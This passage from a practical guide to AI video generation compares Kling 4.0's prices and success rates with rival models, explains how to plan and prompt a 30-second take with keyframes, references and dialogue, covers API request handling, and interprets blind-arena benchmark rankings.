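| Kling 3.0 | 15 seconds | 25 | 35 |
| Kling 4.0, from text or an image | 30 seconds | 35 | 50 |
| Kling 4.0, with references | 30 seconds | 40 | 60 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 30 seconds | 95 | 230 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.2 | 15 seconds | No rate listed | No rate listed |

Adobe lists one Seedance rate per resolution, with no separate charge for sound. At 1080p, Seedance 2.5 costs 4.6 times as much as Kling 4.0 without references. The gap may differ outside Firefly. ByteDance itself charges 70 yuan per million tokens for 720p Seedance 2.5 video without references, compared with 46 yuan for Seedance 2.0, according to 钛媒体. To compare this with Kling's price, a buyer would need to know how many tokens a second of video uses.

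Google's nearest substitute on Adobe's list is Veo 3.1, which costs 50 credits per second at either resolution under a temporary offer. That is the same price as Kling 4.0 at 1080p and more expensive at 720p. Wan 3.0 isn't on the list.

Vidu Q4 Preview, from the Chinese company Shengshu, isn't in Firefly either, but 钛媒体 reports that making a video from an image through its API costs about 0.6 yuan per second at 720p and 0.75 yuan at 1080p. The widely advertised price of 0.09 yuan was the lowest rate in a launch offer, so it is a poor basis for a budget.

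The same article lists Kling's current API rates as 0.9 yuan for 720p, 1.2 yuan for 1080p and 3 yuan for 4K. These match the unit counts that CostBench lists for Kling 3.0 requests with a video as input, so a unit apparently costs one yuan in China. Kling 3.0 with native audio would then cost 0.8 yuan per second at 720p and 1 yuan at 1080p. Vidu would be 25% cheaper than Kling 3.0 at both resolutions, and perhaps half the price of Kling 4.0 if the estimate above is right. 钛媒体 doesn't specify whether Vidu's rates include sound. If they don't, the difference is smaller.

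### The cost of a usable clip

The price per second matters less than the price of a clip that someone can actually use. A usable clip is a take that meets the user's stated requirements, so that nobody has to generate it again. If $c$ is the price per second, $L$ the length in seconds and $p$ the chance that a take is usable, then on average:

$$\text{cost per usable clip}=\frac{c\,L}{p}$$

The division by $p$ comes from the average number of attempts, $N$. The user always pays for one attempt, and with probability $1-p$ it fails and the user starts again, so $N=1+(1-p)N$, which gives $N=1/p$. A model that succeeds a fifth of the time therefore needs five attempts on average.

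The formula assumes that failed takes cost as much as good ones. That seems realistic for Kling, as several complaints on CostBench's page are about failed or off-prompt generations that used up credits without a refund. CostBench's example budget allows two or three attempts per accepted ten-second clip, a success rate of 33% to 50%.

Success rates can matter more than list prices. 钛媒体 cites a figure from the broker 中银证券 that puts Seedance 2.0's success rate at up to about 90%, compared with an earlier industry average of around 20%. At the same price per second, a model with a 20% success rate would cost 4.5 times as much per usable clip as one with a 90% rate. The 90% is a financial analyst's upper figure, and users with strict requirements will probably see a lower rate.

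Suppose every Seedance 2.5 take were usable. At Firefly's 1080p rates, Kling 4.0 would still cost less per usable take as long as more than 22% of its takes were usable, because 50 ÷ 230 is about 0.22. At 720p the threshold is 37%. These figures leave out the time people spend watching failed takes, which can easily cost more than the credits.

The same arithmetic applies to drafts in Flash. If drafting raises the chance that a full take works from 50% to 70%, the average number of full takes needed falls from 2 to about 1.43. Drafting then saves money if the drafts together cost less than about 0.57 of a full take.

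### One long take or three short ones

A long take is more likely to fail than a short one. Suppose each ten-second stretch of a scene succeeds independently with probability 0.8. A 30-second take needs all three stretches to succeed, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the user has to generate an average of 30 ÷ 0.512, or about 58.6 seconds, for each usable take. Three separate ten-second takes need an average of only 3 × 10 ÷ 0.8 = 37.5 seconds, because the user only has to redo the ones that fail.

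At Firefly's 1080p rate, the long take uses about 2,930 credits and the short ones 1,875. The difference depends heavily on how reliable the model is.

| Chance that ten seconds succeed | Chance that 30 seconds succeed | Seconds generated for one long take | Seconds generated for three short takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.857 | 35.0 | 31.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 41.2 | 33.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.512 | 58.6 | 37.5 |
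| 0.6 | 0.216 | 138.9 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 240.0 | 60.0 |

The long take costs about a tenth more for an easy scene, but it can cost four times as much for a hard one, such as a fight between several people.

Failures are probably not independent. A confusing prompt or a poor reference image tends to ruin every stretch of a take, while a take that starts well may be more likely to continue well. If the three stretches always succeeded or failed together, the long take would succeed with probability 0.8 and need the same 37.5 seconds as the short ones. Drift makes the long take less reliable, though, because its last ten seconds are more likely to fail than its first. An editor may also be able to use a good opening from a failed take, which lowers the cost.

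The short takes are cheaper partly because the calculation leaves out the joins between them. A user can take the last frame of one clip as the first keyframe of the next, so that the actor's position and the light match at the cut. But a still frame doesn't record speed or direction, so a runner may suddenly slow down, or a camera that was moving left may stop. The sound also starts afresh with each clip, so the music, background noise or tone of voice can change. Saved subjects and voice samples reduce these differences but don't remove them.

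How much this matters depends on the scene. If the kettle advertisement has three shots anyway (the kitchen, the kettle, someone pouring tea), the short takes lose very little. 数字生命卡兹克 tested a harder case, a chase in which the camera follows a character who knocks over a fruit stall and falls onto a cardboard box. That shot is meant to be continuous, so a visible join would defeat its purpose.

To estimate the risk roughly, suppose the joins are acceptable with probability $r$, and the user has to remake all three short takes when they aren't. The short takes then need $37.5/r$ seconds on average, which equals the long take's average of 58.6 seconds when $r$ is 0.64. If $r$ is lower, the single long take is cheaper, even though it fails almost half the time.

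An average is also a poor budget for a shot the project can't do without. At a success rate of 0.512, the first four long takes have a 6% chance of all failing. A producer who wants to be at least 95% sure of getting the shot should budget for five takes, or 7,500 credits at Firefly's 1080p rate.

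## Directing a 30-second take

Kling does not appear to have published a developer guide for version 4.0. In mid-November, the newest user guide on Kling AI's own site was for 3.0. The most detailed public rules for a 4.0 request are on a reseller's page, Muapi's *Kling 4 API (Kling 4.0 & Kling 4.0 Flash)*. Alibaba Cloud's *Kling* explains most clearly how software sends a request and collects the video, but it covers only version 3.0. Both are good enough for planning, but a developer with access to Kling's own API should check every limit there.

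### What fits in one request

Kling announced the overall limits, and Muapi adds conditions that may or may not apply elsewhere.

| Input | Kling's limit | Muapi's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 8,000 tokens | None listed |
| Keyframes | 10 | One first frame, up to eight in the middle, one last frame |
| All references together | 15 | The same |
| Reference images | 10 | The same |
| Reference clips | 5 | 2 to 30 seconds each, 30 seconds in total |
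| Subjects | 7 | Two to four images each, or one clip of 3 to 8 seconds |
| Voice samples | Count towards the 15 | 3 |

Morphic advertises ten keyframes "plus first and last frame control", which suggests twelve in all, but Muapi's breakdown makes a total of ten more likely. Muapi allows up to four keyframes in a three-second take, rising to ten in takes of nine seconds or more.

A user probably can't fill both the keyframe and the reference allowance in one request. Muapi has separate endpoints (addresses for different kinds of request) for text, references and keyframes. The reference endpoint takes any mix of images, clips, subjects and voices, while the keyframe endpoint lists only frames. 杨's October article also names reference generation and keyframe generation as separate functions for AI agents. Adobe's instructions for Firefly put references and keyframes in consecutive steps but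 don't specify whether one request can contain both. On Alibaba Cloud, Kling 3.0 can combine a first frame with up to three saved subjects, so some platform may well allow a similar mix in 4.0. A cheap test request for a three-second video would be worth making before anyone draws ten keyframes.

The prompt has to mention each input by name. On Muapi the mentions look like @image_1, @video_1, @first_frame or @keyframe_1, and the user chooses the name of a saved subject or voice. Muapi rejects a request if the prompt mentions an input that the request doesn't include. Alibaba Cloud uses a different notation for Kling 3.0, so a prompt copied from one platform to the other needs new mentions.

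Muapi's page lists no limits on file size or format, but Alibaba Cloud's limits for Kling 3.0 are a sensible target. They allow JPEG or PNG images without transparency, 300 to 8,000 pixels on each side and up to 10 MB. Clips can be MP4 or MOV, at 24 to 60 frames per second and up to 200 MB.

### One continuous shot or several

An unbroken shot suits an action that the viewer needs to follow continuously, such as a chase. Several shots suit a conversation, because the video can cut to whoever is speaking. Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Model User Guide* describes a multi-shot mode that plans these cuts automatically, including the usual alternation between two speakers.

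Cuts also make it easier for the model to produce a convincing video. Viewers expect the angle and background to change at a cut, so a small mismatch in the furniture is harder to notice there than in an unbroken shot.

Kling 3.0 has a setting that turns multiple shots on or off. Muapi lists no such setting for 4.0, so you have to specify one shot or several in the prompt. 数字生命卡兹克 ended the prompt for a fight in a lift by asking for one take, clear action and no slow motion. The prompt for an unbroken shot should also explain how the camera gets from each view to the next. For example, "a close-up of her hand" is more likely to cause a cut than "the camera moves in to her hand".

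### Timed beats

Kling AI's prompt guide for version 3.0 recommends describing the subject, action, setting, camera, lighting and mood. That is enough for a five-second clip. A prompt for a 30-second take also needs to include when each event happens, or the model may stretch the opening to 20 seconds and rush the ending.

The usual method is to divide the prompt into beats, each with a start and end time. Morphic's example for Kling 4.0 has rain on a shop window from 0 to 8 seconds and the owner turning the sign to "open" from 8 to 20. These times are only part of the prompt text, whereas Kling 3.0 has a stricter system in which each shot has its own description and duration. According to Runware's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Omni 4K*, a request can have up to six of these segments, each with at most 512 characters, and their durations must add up to that of the video. Neither Muapi nor Morphic lists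 this system for 4.0, so beats are likely to start somewhat early or late, and it's safer to keep anything essential out of the last second.

Four to six beats are probably enough for 30 seconds. Acting out the plan with a stopwatch quickly shows whether any beat needs more time than it has, such as nine seconds of action planned for five.

It helps if each action within a beat causes the next. In 数字生命卡兹克's fight scene in a lift, a man throws a punch, and the hero dodges, grabs the attacker's wrist, turns and strikes with an elbow. The writer liked the result largely because a viewer could follow what the characters were doing and why. A sequence like this is also easy to check, because a missing step is obvious.

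Prompts don't need to fill the 8,000-token limit, because Kling 4.0 expands them by itself. The user's main task is to specify what matters and exclude what would ruin the take. For Kling 3.0 Omni, now.cn's *Kling-v3-Omni/多模态视频生成* recommends writing exclusions as negative sentences in the main prompt, even though the API has a separate field for them. Typical examples are "no music" and "no other people".

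数字生命卡兹克 also tried a 30-second circus scene from text alone. The long prompt included a fast dive, a narrow curtained doorway, several performers, a flock of pigeons and a switch to slow motion, all in one shot. The writer was happy with the video, but it is little evidence of how often such a prompt works. The article shows only nine generated clips, while by a low estimate the writer spent 20,000 credits that evening, enough for 44 takes of 30 seconds in 1080p at 450 credits each.

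### Keyframe or reference

A keyframe is better when one moment has to look exactly right, such as a final product shot with space for a caption. A reference is better when a person or object has to stay recognisable throughout.

Each keyframe should show a change that a text prompt alone might not produce, such as a new position, an open door or a different room. A keyframe that shows what would happen anyway adds a constraint but no information. If it differs slightly from what the model would have generated, the model may have to alter the video to match it.

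Keyframe spacing depends on the action. If an actor needs four seconds to cross a kitchen, the keyframes that show the actor on each side should be at least four seconds apart. If they are closer together, the actor may slide or change shape on the way. If the gap is much longer than four seconds, the model has to add action to fill it.

It isn't clear how precisely a user can time the middle keyframes. Kling promises that creators can set them freely, but Muapi's page lists no field for a keyframe's time. Runware's general request format has such a field, but for Kling 3.0 it accepts only the first and last positions. The safest plan is to space the keyframes evenly and write the same times in the prompt, which works whether the platform distributes the images evenly or the model follows the prompt.

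All the keyframes should look as if one camera took them on one day, with the same clothes, light and lens. On Muapi the video takes its aspect ratio from the first frame, so the user should crop every image to match. Kling Image 4.0 can generate up to ten coherent images at once, which is also the keyframe limit. In *首发实测Kling Image 4.0*, 毕 (2026) tried it on photographs, comics and storyboards, and found the detail good but the realism of one portrait slightly flawed. Any flaw in a keyframe will probably appear in the video, so the user should check each image at full size first.

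数字生命卡兹克 made a short holiday video from four keyframes and praised the transitions. This is only one clip, and it used fewer than half the permitted keyframes, so planning a take with ten keyframes is still experimental.

The main choice of reference is between a single image and a saved subject. A single image is enough for a room or a style, but a person or product that turns around needs a subject with several views. According to Runware, a subject in Kling 3.0 is made from either a video or a front view plus one to three other angles. Only a subject made from images can have a voice, so images are the safer choice for anyone who speaks.

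When a request has several references, the prompt should say what each one is for. 数字生命卡兹克 supplied a clip from a *Lord of the Rings* film and pictures of a new setting, a robot and the robot's happy face. The prompt kept the clip's framing and camera movement, moved the scene to the new setting, and replaced the wizard with the robot. It specified that the robot should look worried until a butterfly reached its hand, then look happy. The writer doesn't say how many attempts failed, but the prompt is a good example because it makes clear what each input is for.

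### Guides for layout and movement

Some camera moves are hard to describe in words. Kling 4.0 accepts several kinds of rough material that can show them instead.

A storyboard takes the least work to make. It shows the order and framing of the shots, but not how fast anything moves. It suits a take with several shots, where the order matters more than the exact path of the camera.

An untextured 3D preview shows the camera's path, the position of each object and the timing. It takes longer to make, and is most useful to a studio that already plans its scenes in 3D. A depth video shows much the same things. A small team can make one by filming a rehearsal on a phone and running the footage through depth-estimation software. The rehearsal doesn't need the right actor, clothes or room.

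Ordinary footage works too, but more of its content may appear in the result. If the rehearsal is filmed in an office, an office chair could turn up in the finished kitchen scene. The prompt should therefore limit the clip's use, for example to "camera path and timing only".

A guide that covers all 30 seconds uses Muapi's entire allowance for reference clips. It also raises Muapi's price for the take by about a fifth, so it makes sense to try the prompt without a guide first.

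### Dialogue, accents and voices

For dialogue, the prompt should contain the exact line in quotation marks, the name of the speaker and the accent. In Morphic's example, a tailor says "Welcome back" in English with a soft British accent. If two people are in the picture, the prompt should also describe what the silent one is doing, which makes it less likely that both mouths move.

People speaking English calmly say roughly two and a half words per second, so a six-second beat has room for about 15 words at most, and fewer if the actor also has to sit down or pick something up.

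Describing an accent in the prompt is enough for a character who appears once, but a voice sample is better for one who returns in later videos, provided the speaker has agreed to this use. The accent in the prompt should match the sample, since the model may otherwise follow either.

fal, which hosts models for developers, gives some further rules for Kling 3.0. Ordinary English speech should be in lower case, with capitals for acronyms and proper names. The same instructions support only Chinese and English speech, and lines in other languages come out translated into English. Kling 4.0 has a much longer list of languages, so a Spanish line that comes back in English may be a sign that the platform has sent the request to an older model.

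Text that should appear on screen, such as on a sign or package, also belongs in quotation marks. Kling is advertised as keeping this text legible while the camera moves. For a brand name or price, it is still safer to leave the surface blank and add the text in an editing program, because then nobody has to check the spelling in every frame.

### A 30-second scene in full

The kettle manufacturer from the earlier examples has chosen an unbroken shot because the camera will follow the kettle from the stove to the table. The plan below is an untested illustration.

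| Time | Action | Camera | Sound | Keyframe at the start of the beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 s | The kettle heats on a gas stove at dawn | Starts close and moves slowly back | Quiet hiss of the flame | 0 s: the manufacturer's photograph |
| 6–12 s | A woman comes in and walks to the stove | Turns to keep her and the kettle in view | Footsteps on wood | 6 s: the woman in the doorway |
| 12–18 s | The kettle whistles; she turns off the flame and lifts it | Moves in towards her hand | A whistle that rises and fades | 12 s: her hand above the handle, with steam |
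| 18–24 s | She carries the kettle to the table and fills a mug | Follows the kettle | Pouring water | 18 s: the kettle in her hand, halfway to the table |
| 24–30 s | She puts it down, looks up and speaks | Comes to rest | One spoken line | 24 s: the kettle on the table, the woman behind it |

A sixth keyframe at 30 seconds shows the final picture, with an empty wall on the left for the caption. The keyframes are six seconds apart, so even distribution gives the same times as the table.

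On Muapi the manufacturer has to choose between keyframes and references. References are the better start here, because the kettle has to look right for the whole take and the woman's voice should match the company's other advertisements. The request needs four of the 15 permitted references:

- @kettle, a subject made from four photographs: front, back, side and top
- @anna, a subject made from three photographs: face, profile and full length
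- @image_1, a photograph of the kitchen
- @anna_voice, a recording of the actor's voice

The prompt then follows the table.

> This is a realistic 30-second shot with no cuts. It is early morning, with blue light from the window and warm light from the stove. The room is the kitchen in @image_1. The kettle is always @kettle and keeps the same handle, spout and colour. The woman is @anna, in a green jumper.
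>
> 0–6s: The camera starts close to @kettle on a lit gas stove and moves slowly back. The flame hisses quietly.
>
> 6–12s: @anna comes in through the door on the right and walks to the stove. The camera turns to keep her and the kettle in view. Her footsteps sound on the wooden floor.
>
> 12–18s: Steam rises from the spout and the kettle whistles. The camera moves in as @anna turns off the flame. The whistle fades and she lifts the kettle by its handle.
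>
> 18–24s: The camera follows the kettle as she carries it to the table and pours hot water into a white mug.
>
> 24–30s: She puts the kettle down next to the mug, looks into the camera and says in @anna_voice, with a soft British accent: "Some mornings need a second cup." She smiles and stays still. The wall on the left is empty.
>
> There is no music, and no other people or writing appear in the picture.

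The spoken line has six words and takes about two and a half seconds, which leaves her time to put the kettle down first. The fourth beat is the tightest because she has to walk and pour within six seconds. If the stopwatch shows she can't, the table should be closer to the stove.

A Flash draft can run for up to 20 seconds, which is enough to cover the first three beats. Muapi's Flash service doesn't accept a separate voice sample, though the user can attach one to the subject. These beats have no dialogue, so the draft can leave out @anna_voice.

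If the references work but the final composition keeps coming out wrong, the manufacturer can switch to the keyframe endpoint. The prompt keeps its beats but refers to the six images as @first_frame, @keyframe_1 to @keyframe_4 and @last_frame. Muapi lists no subjects or voice samples for keyframe requests, so only the images would keep the kettle consistent, and only the prompt's description of the accent would guide the voice. The manufacturer also can't test this version properly with Flash, which on Muapi accepts no keyframes beyond the first frame.

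### Sending the request and collecting the file

On a platform such as Firefly, the user now clicks a button, waits and downloads an MP4. With an API, the customer's software has to do this work. The details here come mainly from Alibaba Cloud's documentation for Kling 3.0.

The software must authenticate, or prove that it belongs to a paying customer, by sending a secret API key with every request. The key should stay on the customer's server, because anyone who has it can spend the customer's money. On Alibaba Cloud, the key, the model and the API address must belong to the same region.

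Next, the software submits the prompt, the links to the input files, and settings such as length, shape and resolution. It's best to set everything explicitly, because a Kling 3.0 request that leaves out the optional settings produces five seconds of silent video at 1080p. Muapi sells native Kling 4.0 alongside services named "Kling 4 Standard", "Pro", "4K" and "Omni", which run on its existing Kling pipeline, so a customer who picks one of those may not be getting the new model.

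The server replies with a task ID, not a video. The software should save the ID immediately, along with the prompt and settings. It can then poll the server (ask for the task's status at regular intervals). Alibaba Cloud suggests polling every 15 seconds. A task normally goes from "pending" to "running" and then to "succeeded" or "failed".

Alibaba Cloud says Kling 3.0 usually takes one to five minutes to generate a video. In its sample response, a silent five-second clip at 720p took 37 seconds. A 30-second take in 4.0 will probably take longer, so the software should use a long timeout. Alibaba Cloud deletes the task ID after 24 hours, and the status then becomes "unknown".

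Many platforms can also notify you through a webhook or callback when the video is ready. This saves a lot of polling in a large batch, but notifications can get lost. CometAPI, another reseller, advises developers to poll by default, add callbacks if needed, and confirm the final status by polling.

When the task succeeds, the server returns a link to the video. The software should download the file at once and store it permanently, because the link expires. It lasts 30 days on Alibaba Cloud but only 24 hours on another service for Kling 3.0, according to EvoLink's *Kling-V3 画像から動画*.

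Errors fall into two groups, depending on whether trying again can help.

| Error | What to do |
|---|---|
| Invalid parameter | Correct the request, because the same one will fail again |
| Invalid key | Replace the key |
| Insufficient quota | Add money to the account |
| No access to the model | Ask the platform to enable it |
| Too many requests | Wait, then retry with longer and longer pauses |
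| Internal server error | Retry a few times, then contact the platform |

Submitting a job twice is an expensive mistake. If polling fails, the software should poll again with the same ID instead of sending a new request. Duplicates are harder to avoid when the connection breaks before the ID arrives, because the task may or may not exist. Runware avoids this by having the customer's software choose a unique ID before it sends the request. On other platforms, a person should check the account's task list before the software tries again.

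### What to change when a take fails

Nobody appears to have published failure statistics for Kling 4.0. The causes below are educated guesses from how such models work.

| What goes wrong | Likely cause | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| A cut interrupts the continuous shot | A beat describes a new view but not how the camera reaches it | Describe the camera's path |
| The ending is missing or rushed | Too much action in the earlier beats | Remove one action |
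| People or objects melt between keyframes | The keyframes disagree or are too close together | Remove the keyframe where the change starts |
| The scene hardly moves | The keyframes are nearly identical, or the beat has no visible action | Add one clear action |
| The product changes shape when it turns | The subject has no picture from that angle | Add a photograph from that angle |
| Objects from a reference clip appear in the scene | The prompt doesn't limit what the clip is for | Limit it to movement, or use a depth version |
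| Grey surfaces or storyboard borders appear | The model has copied the look of the guide | Describe the real materials and light |
| Speech is hurried or cut off | The line is too long for the beat | Shorten the line |
| The wrong person speaks | The prompt doesn't tie the line to a speaker | Put the speaker's name directly before the line |
| The accent is wrong | The prompt and the voice sample conflict | Remove the accent from the prompt |

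Changing one thing at a time is best, but a single better take may still be luck because each take starts from different random noise. Alibaba Cloud's settings for Kling 3.0 include no way to keep the noise the same. Two or three takes with each version of the prompt give a fairer comparison, and Flash makes this affordable.

If most of a take is good, editing it may be cheaper than starting again, and Adobe recommends this for Kling 3.0. Kling 4.0 can add, change or remove objects in an existing video and alter its weather, colours or materials, according to 杨. Editing suits a mug in the wrong colour, but it's less likely to save a take in which the woman never reaches the stove, because every later beat depends on her getting there.

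### Videos longer than 30 seconds

Kling has promised an extension feature that will lengthen a video in several steps to a total of two minutes, but does not appear to have released it yet. Morphic still lists it as coming soon, and Muapi offers no extension service for 4.0.

Kling already offered extensions up to three minutes for videos from much older models, according to an April 2025 company announcement (The Manila Times, 2025). Users could write a new prompt for each extension and generate several versions to choose from. Extensions in 4.0 may work similarly, but Kling hasn't explained how long each one will be or whether it will accept new keyframes and references.

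Until the feature arrives, a longer video has to be joined from separate takes, and the movement may jump at the joins. Kling 3.0 on Alibaba Cloud may reduce this risk, because one request can include both a first frame and a reference clip. The clip could be the final seconds of the previous take, which would give the model information about movement as well as position. The resulting video can last at most ten seconds and has no newly generated sound, and the model may repeat the movement instead of continuing it.

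For most projects it's easier to plan a cut at the 30-second mark. If the kettle advertisement needed a second scene, it could start in the garden, with the woman already holding her mug.

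## Testing whether the output is good enough

Public tests put Kling 4.0 among the best video models, but they don't establish that it beats its main rivals. They also provide little evidence about 30-second takes, because most of them use much shorter videos. A company that wants to rely on the model should therefore test it on its own work.

### Seven scenes, four models

The most useful comparison so far is *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？我们帮你测完了*, published on 15 November 2026 by Guangzhui Intelligence (光锥智能), the Chinese outlet that wrote the article on the price war. The outlet gave the same prompts to Kling 4.0, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, Shengshu's Vidu Q4 Preview and Alibaba's Wan 3.0.

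| Scene | Task | Best result | How Kling 4.0 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office fight | Fast punches, a slap in slow motion, a fall over a desk | Seedance | Good punches, but a pair of glasses flew off implausibly and its white lenses broke into black pieces |
| Lottery ticket | A man goes from grief to joy, then freezes and gives a bitter smile | Seedance | Good overall, but the face distorted too much in the moment of joy |
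| Melon stall | Reproduce people and props from reference images | Wan | The base of the scales turned green and the number on them changed |
| Dance contest | Nine moves in a fixed order | Seedance | Left out one move, and a toy gun floated out of a jacket |
| Spaghetti | Twirl pasta on a fork, eat it, drink some juice | No clear winner | Left out the twirling, but the woman moved naturally and the pasta looked normal |
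| Newton's cradle | Five hanging steel balls pass on a collision | Kling | Realistic speed and no errors |
| Moving flame | A lighter moves around a face in a dark room | Seedance | Good at first, but the light under the chin changed a second late and the ending went wrong |

Kling clearly won the Newton's cradle test, in which the first ball strikes the row and only the last one should swing out. Seedance got the motion roughly right but too slow. Vidu's balls overlapped and started flying around after five seconds, and Wan's moved incorrectly from the start.

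The melon stall scene matters most to anyone selling a product, and every model changed something in it. Vidu got only the parasol wrong, while Seedance lost a bystander's scooter and made a U-shaped magnet round. Wan was the only one to copy the parasol exactly, but its melon flesh turned from white to red during the scene. Kling altered a number, which is a worse fault for an advertiser than a wrong parasol because the number could be a price. On the other hand, Kling and Vidu both showed the bystander reacting to the argument, which the prompt hadn't explicitly asked for.

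Vidu fitted all nine dance moves into a take of at most 16 seconds, and Seedance and Wan also generated essentially the whole sequence. The length of the prompt alone therefore doesn't explain why Kling's video is missing a move.

Guangzhui also set out to judge speed and failed attempts, but its accounts of the scenes cover only how the videos looked and sounded. They describe one video per model and don't give the number of takes per prompt. The outlet mentions spending 100 yuan on just a few videos, so it probably didn't make many. Another take might have been better or worse, for example by including the missing dance move or getting the cradle wrong.

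### How little seven wins and losses prove

Seedance did clearly better than Kling in four of the seven scenes. The winner of the melon stall scene depends on which altered prop bothers you more. If Seedance wins that one too, it wins five of the seven.

If the two models were equally good, each scene would be like a coin toss. Seven tosses have 128 possible sequences, and 58 of them contain at least five heads or at least five tails. One model or the other would therefore win by at least 5–2 in 45% of such tests.

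A 95% confidence interval expresses the same uncertainty as a range of true win rates, which for five wins in seven runs from 29% to 96%. If the true rate were 29%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of five or more wins, and if it were 96%, there would be the same chance of five or fewer. Seedance could therefore be far better than Kling on scenes like these, or noticeably worse.

Guangzhui picked seven difficult scenes that tend to expose the faults of video models. They aren't a random sample of what the user wants to make, which calculating the interval also requires, so the individual faults are more informative than the score. Altered props, missing steps and light that lags behind its source are faults to look for when testing Kling 4.0.

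### Praise from people close to Kling

爱范儿 published *可灵4.0首发实测，国产AI视频再次掀桌？* (2026) on 29 September, the day after the announcement. Its testers used the model to make a sword fight in a bamboo forest, a chase and fight on a rooftop, a palace conspiracy in the style of *Dune* and a tense family dinner in Cantonese. They praised the stable camera, the consistent characters and the father's lip movements.

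They also tried the keyframes on a road-movie sequence and said it followed their planned compositions exactly. That is encouraging, but the sequence used jump cuts, which are easier for the model than an unbroken shot.

The article describes its trial almost entirely favourably and gives no count of failed takes. Much of the rest repeats Kling's list of features but omits the "coming soon" label on 4K and HDR. The article is tagged 可灵全能班底 (roughly "Kling's all-round crew"), which looks like a campaign name. This doesn't prove that Kling paid for the article, but I would give the article little weight in a purchasing decision.

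The film productions in Kling's publicity need the same caution. Besides Kim Sung-su's *Worm Train*, 杨's October article describes *MINIBOTS*, an independent animation whose makers used Kling 4.0's references to design action and camera movement. In a passage about an industry discussion that Kling organised at the Toronto film festival's market, the article quotes John Adams and Diane Shorthouse, co-founders of Evolutionary Films, praising the camera movement and the consistency between several characters. Both films were still in production. They are evidence that skilled teams found the model worth using, but they don't show how many takes each shot needed.

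### How a blind arena works

A blind arena avoids some of these problems by collecting thousands of votes. A voter sees two videos made from the same prompt, without knowing which models made them, and picks the better one. The arena then turns the votes into a rating for each model, usually on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that a voter prefers A is:

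$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A 30-point lead gives an expected win rate of $1 ÷ (1 + 10^{-0.075})$, or about 54%. A 100-point lead gives 64%, and a 300-point lead 85%. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, so ratings from different arenas can't be compared.

Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* explains one such ranking in detail. The company fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, finding the ratings that make those votes most likely. The ratings of two video models can therefore be compared even if voters have rarely seen the two side by side, as long as both have been compared with the same other models.

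Artificial Analysis counts only votes from evaluators it has screened. About one in five comparisons in its text-to-video sessions is a check with an obvious answer, and it discards the whole session if the evaluator fails these checks. It also adjusts every video to a similar loudness so that no model wins by being louder.

But its standard video lasts ten seconds, so the ranking doesn't measure whether a model's output stays coherent for 20 or 30 seconds.

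### Where Kling 4.0 stands

Arena (2026), a site that runs public blind votes, ranked Kling 4.0 fourth of 51 text-to-video models on 1 December. The win rates below are calculated with the Elo formula.

| Model | Rating | Kling 4.0's expected win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | 1,541 | 45% |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash (Google) | 1,514 | 49% |
| Kling 4.0 | 1,505 | – |
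| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 (xAI) | 1,487 | 53% |
| Seedance 2.5 at 720p | 1,487 | 53% |
| Wan 3.0 | 1,476 | 54% |
| MiniMax H3 | 1,456 | 57% |
| Veo 3.1 with sound (Google) | 1,364 | 69% |

Google's original Gemini Omni Flash was third with 1,511. In Arena's image-to-video ranking, Kling was second with 1,498, behind Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash with 1,510. That gap implies that voters prefer the leader in 52% of matchups, so they barely distinguish the two.

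Kling is ahead of Seedance on Arena, whereas Seedance did better in Guangzhui's scenes. The results don't necessarily conflict. Arena's users write different prompts, its Seedance entry runs at 720p, and a model with a 53% win rate will often lose a contest of seven scenes.

Arena's ranking doesn't include margins of error for these ratings, but you can estimate them. With $n$ votes against similar opponents, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of about $0.98/\sqrt{n}$. In that range, one percentage point equals about seven Elo points, so the rating's margin is about $680/\sqrt{n}$ points, or ±22 for 1,000 votes and ±10 for 5,000. The estimate fits Arena's figures for language models. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists a margin of ±10 for a new model with 4,273 votes.

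So Kling's 18-point lead over Seedance 2.5 could be chance if Kling had only 1,000 votes, but probably not if it had many thousands. Close ranks are unstable. For example, Seedance 2.0 was sixth and Seedance 2.5 seventh in mid-November, but they had swapped places by December.

*AI Video Benchmarks Explained*, a guide on ponpon.ai, treats models within 30 to 50 points of each other as essentially tied. That is good advice for someone choosing a model for a few clips. With enough votes, though, a 40-point gap can reflect a real difference rather than chance, and a studio that makes thousands of clips might notice it.

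Arena's entry is labelled kling-4.0-20261103, which suggests that voters saw a version from almost two weeks after the API opened, dated 3 November. Trials run before that date may have used a slightly different model.

### Rankings with and without sound

Arena ranks silent models and models with sound in the same list, so you can't tell from Kling's rating how good its sound is. Artificial Analysis ranks the two groups separately, and its older results show why this matters.

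In June, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* showed Seedance 2.0 ahead of Kling 3.0 at 1080p by 118 points. On the silent ranking, the gap was only 23 points. From these gaps, we would expect voters to prefer Seedance 53% of the time without sound and 66% with it. Kling 3.0's pictures were nearly as popular as Seedance's, so its main weakness was sound. Whether Kling 4.0 has fixed this is probably the most important question for anyone making videos with dialogue.

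Kling 4.0 was not yet on Artificial Analysis' image-to-video ranking with sound on 26 October, five days after the API opened. The site's *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* had two versions of Kling 3.0 in 17th and 18th place out of 23. MiniMax H3 was first, 140 points above the lower-ranked Kling version. On Arena's image-to-video list, Kling 4.0 is three points ahead of MiniMax H3. These results suggest that Kling 4.0 is a large improvement on 3.0, although the two sites use different voters and prompts.

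Artificial Analysis has since introduced a new version of its rankings. The new text-to-video rankings fix Kling 3.0 at 1,000 points, which makes it easy to compare Kling 4.0 with it. A rating of 1,100 for Kling 4.0 would mean that voters prefer it to 3.0 about 64% of the time.

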